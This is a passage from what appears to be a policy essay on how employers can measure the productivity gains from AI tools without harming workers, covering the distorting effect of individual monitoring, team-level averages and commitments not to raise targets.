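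Monitoring can also reduce the gain the employer is trying to measure. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers sorted items into categories with the help of AI recommendations. When a human-resources specialist could see how much they relied on the AI, their reliance fell by 14%, and the share of correct answers fell by 2.7 percentage points. The specialist could also see their accuracy, so the workers were making their results look worse to avoid seeming dependent on AI. A nurse who knows her manager reads the AI scribe's usage log may type notes the software could have drafted.

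Most of the proposed measures do not require data on named workers. A sample of 500 timed visits across 100 clinicians includes only five per clinician, which is too few to judge any individual but enough to show whether visits got longer overall. An outside researcher could hold the individual records and give managers only averages for large teams, much as the German and Italian call centers that O'Brady studied allow only team-level monitoring.

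In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the harm comes from rewarding a measure, not from collecting it. But when the payments stopped in Scotland, some doctors probably stopped filling in the boxes, and researchers could no longer tell missing care from missing records. Measures without rewards therefore work best when they don't depend on workers' own entries, which is a reason to prefer software logs, observers and clients' answers.

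The employer could also drop some metrics it already uses. A clinic that adopted the set and stopped ranking physicians by visits per session would collect more information in total but put less pressure on its physicians.

Reporting only team averages doesn't stop managers from raising targets when workers save time. A manager who learns that the average nurse now has 43 spare minutes can raise everyone's workload without seeing individual data. Workers who agree to the measurements would therefore also need a promise about targets, such as a cap on clients that stays in place for a fixed period whatever the evaluation finds.
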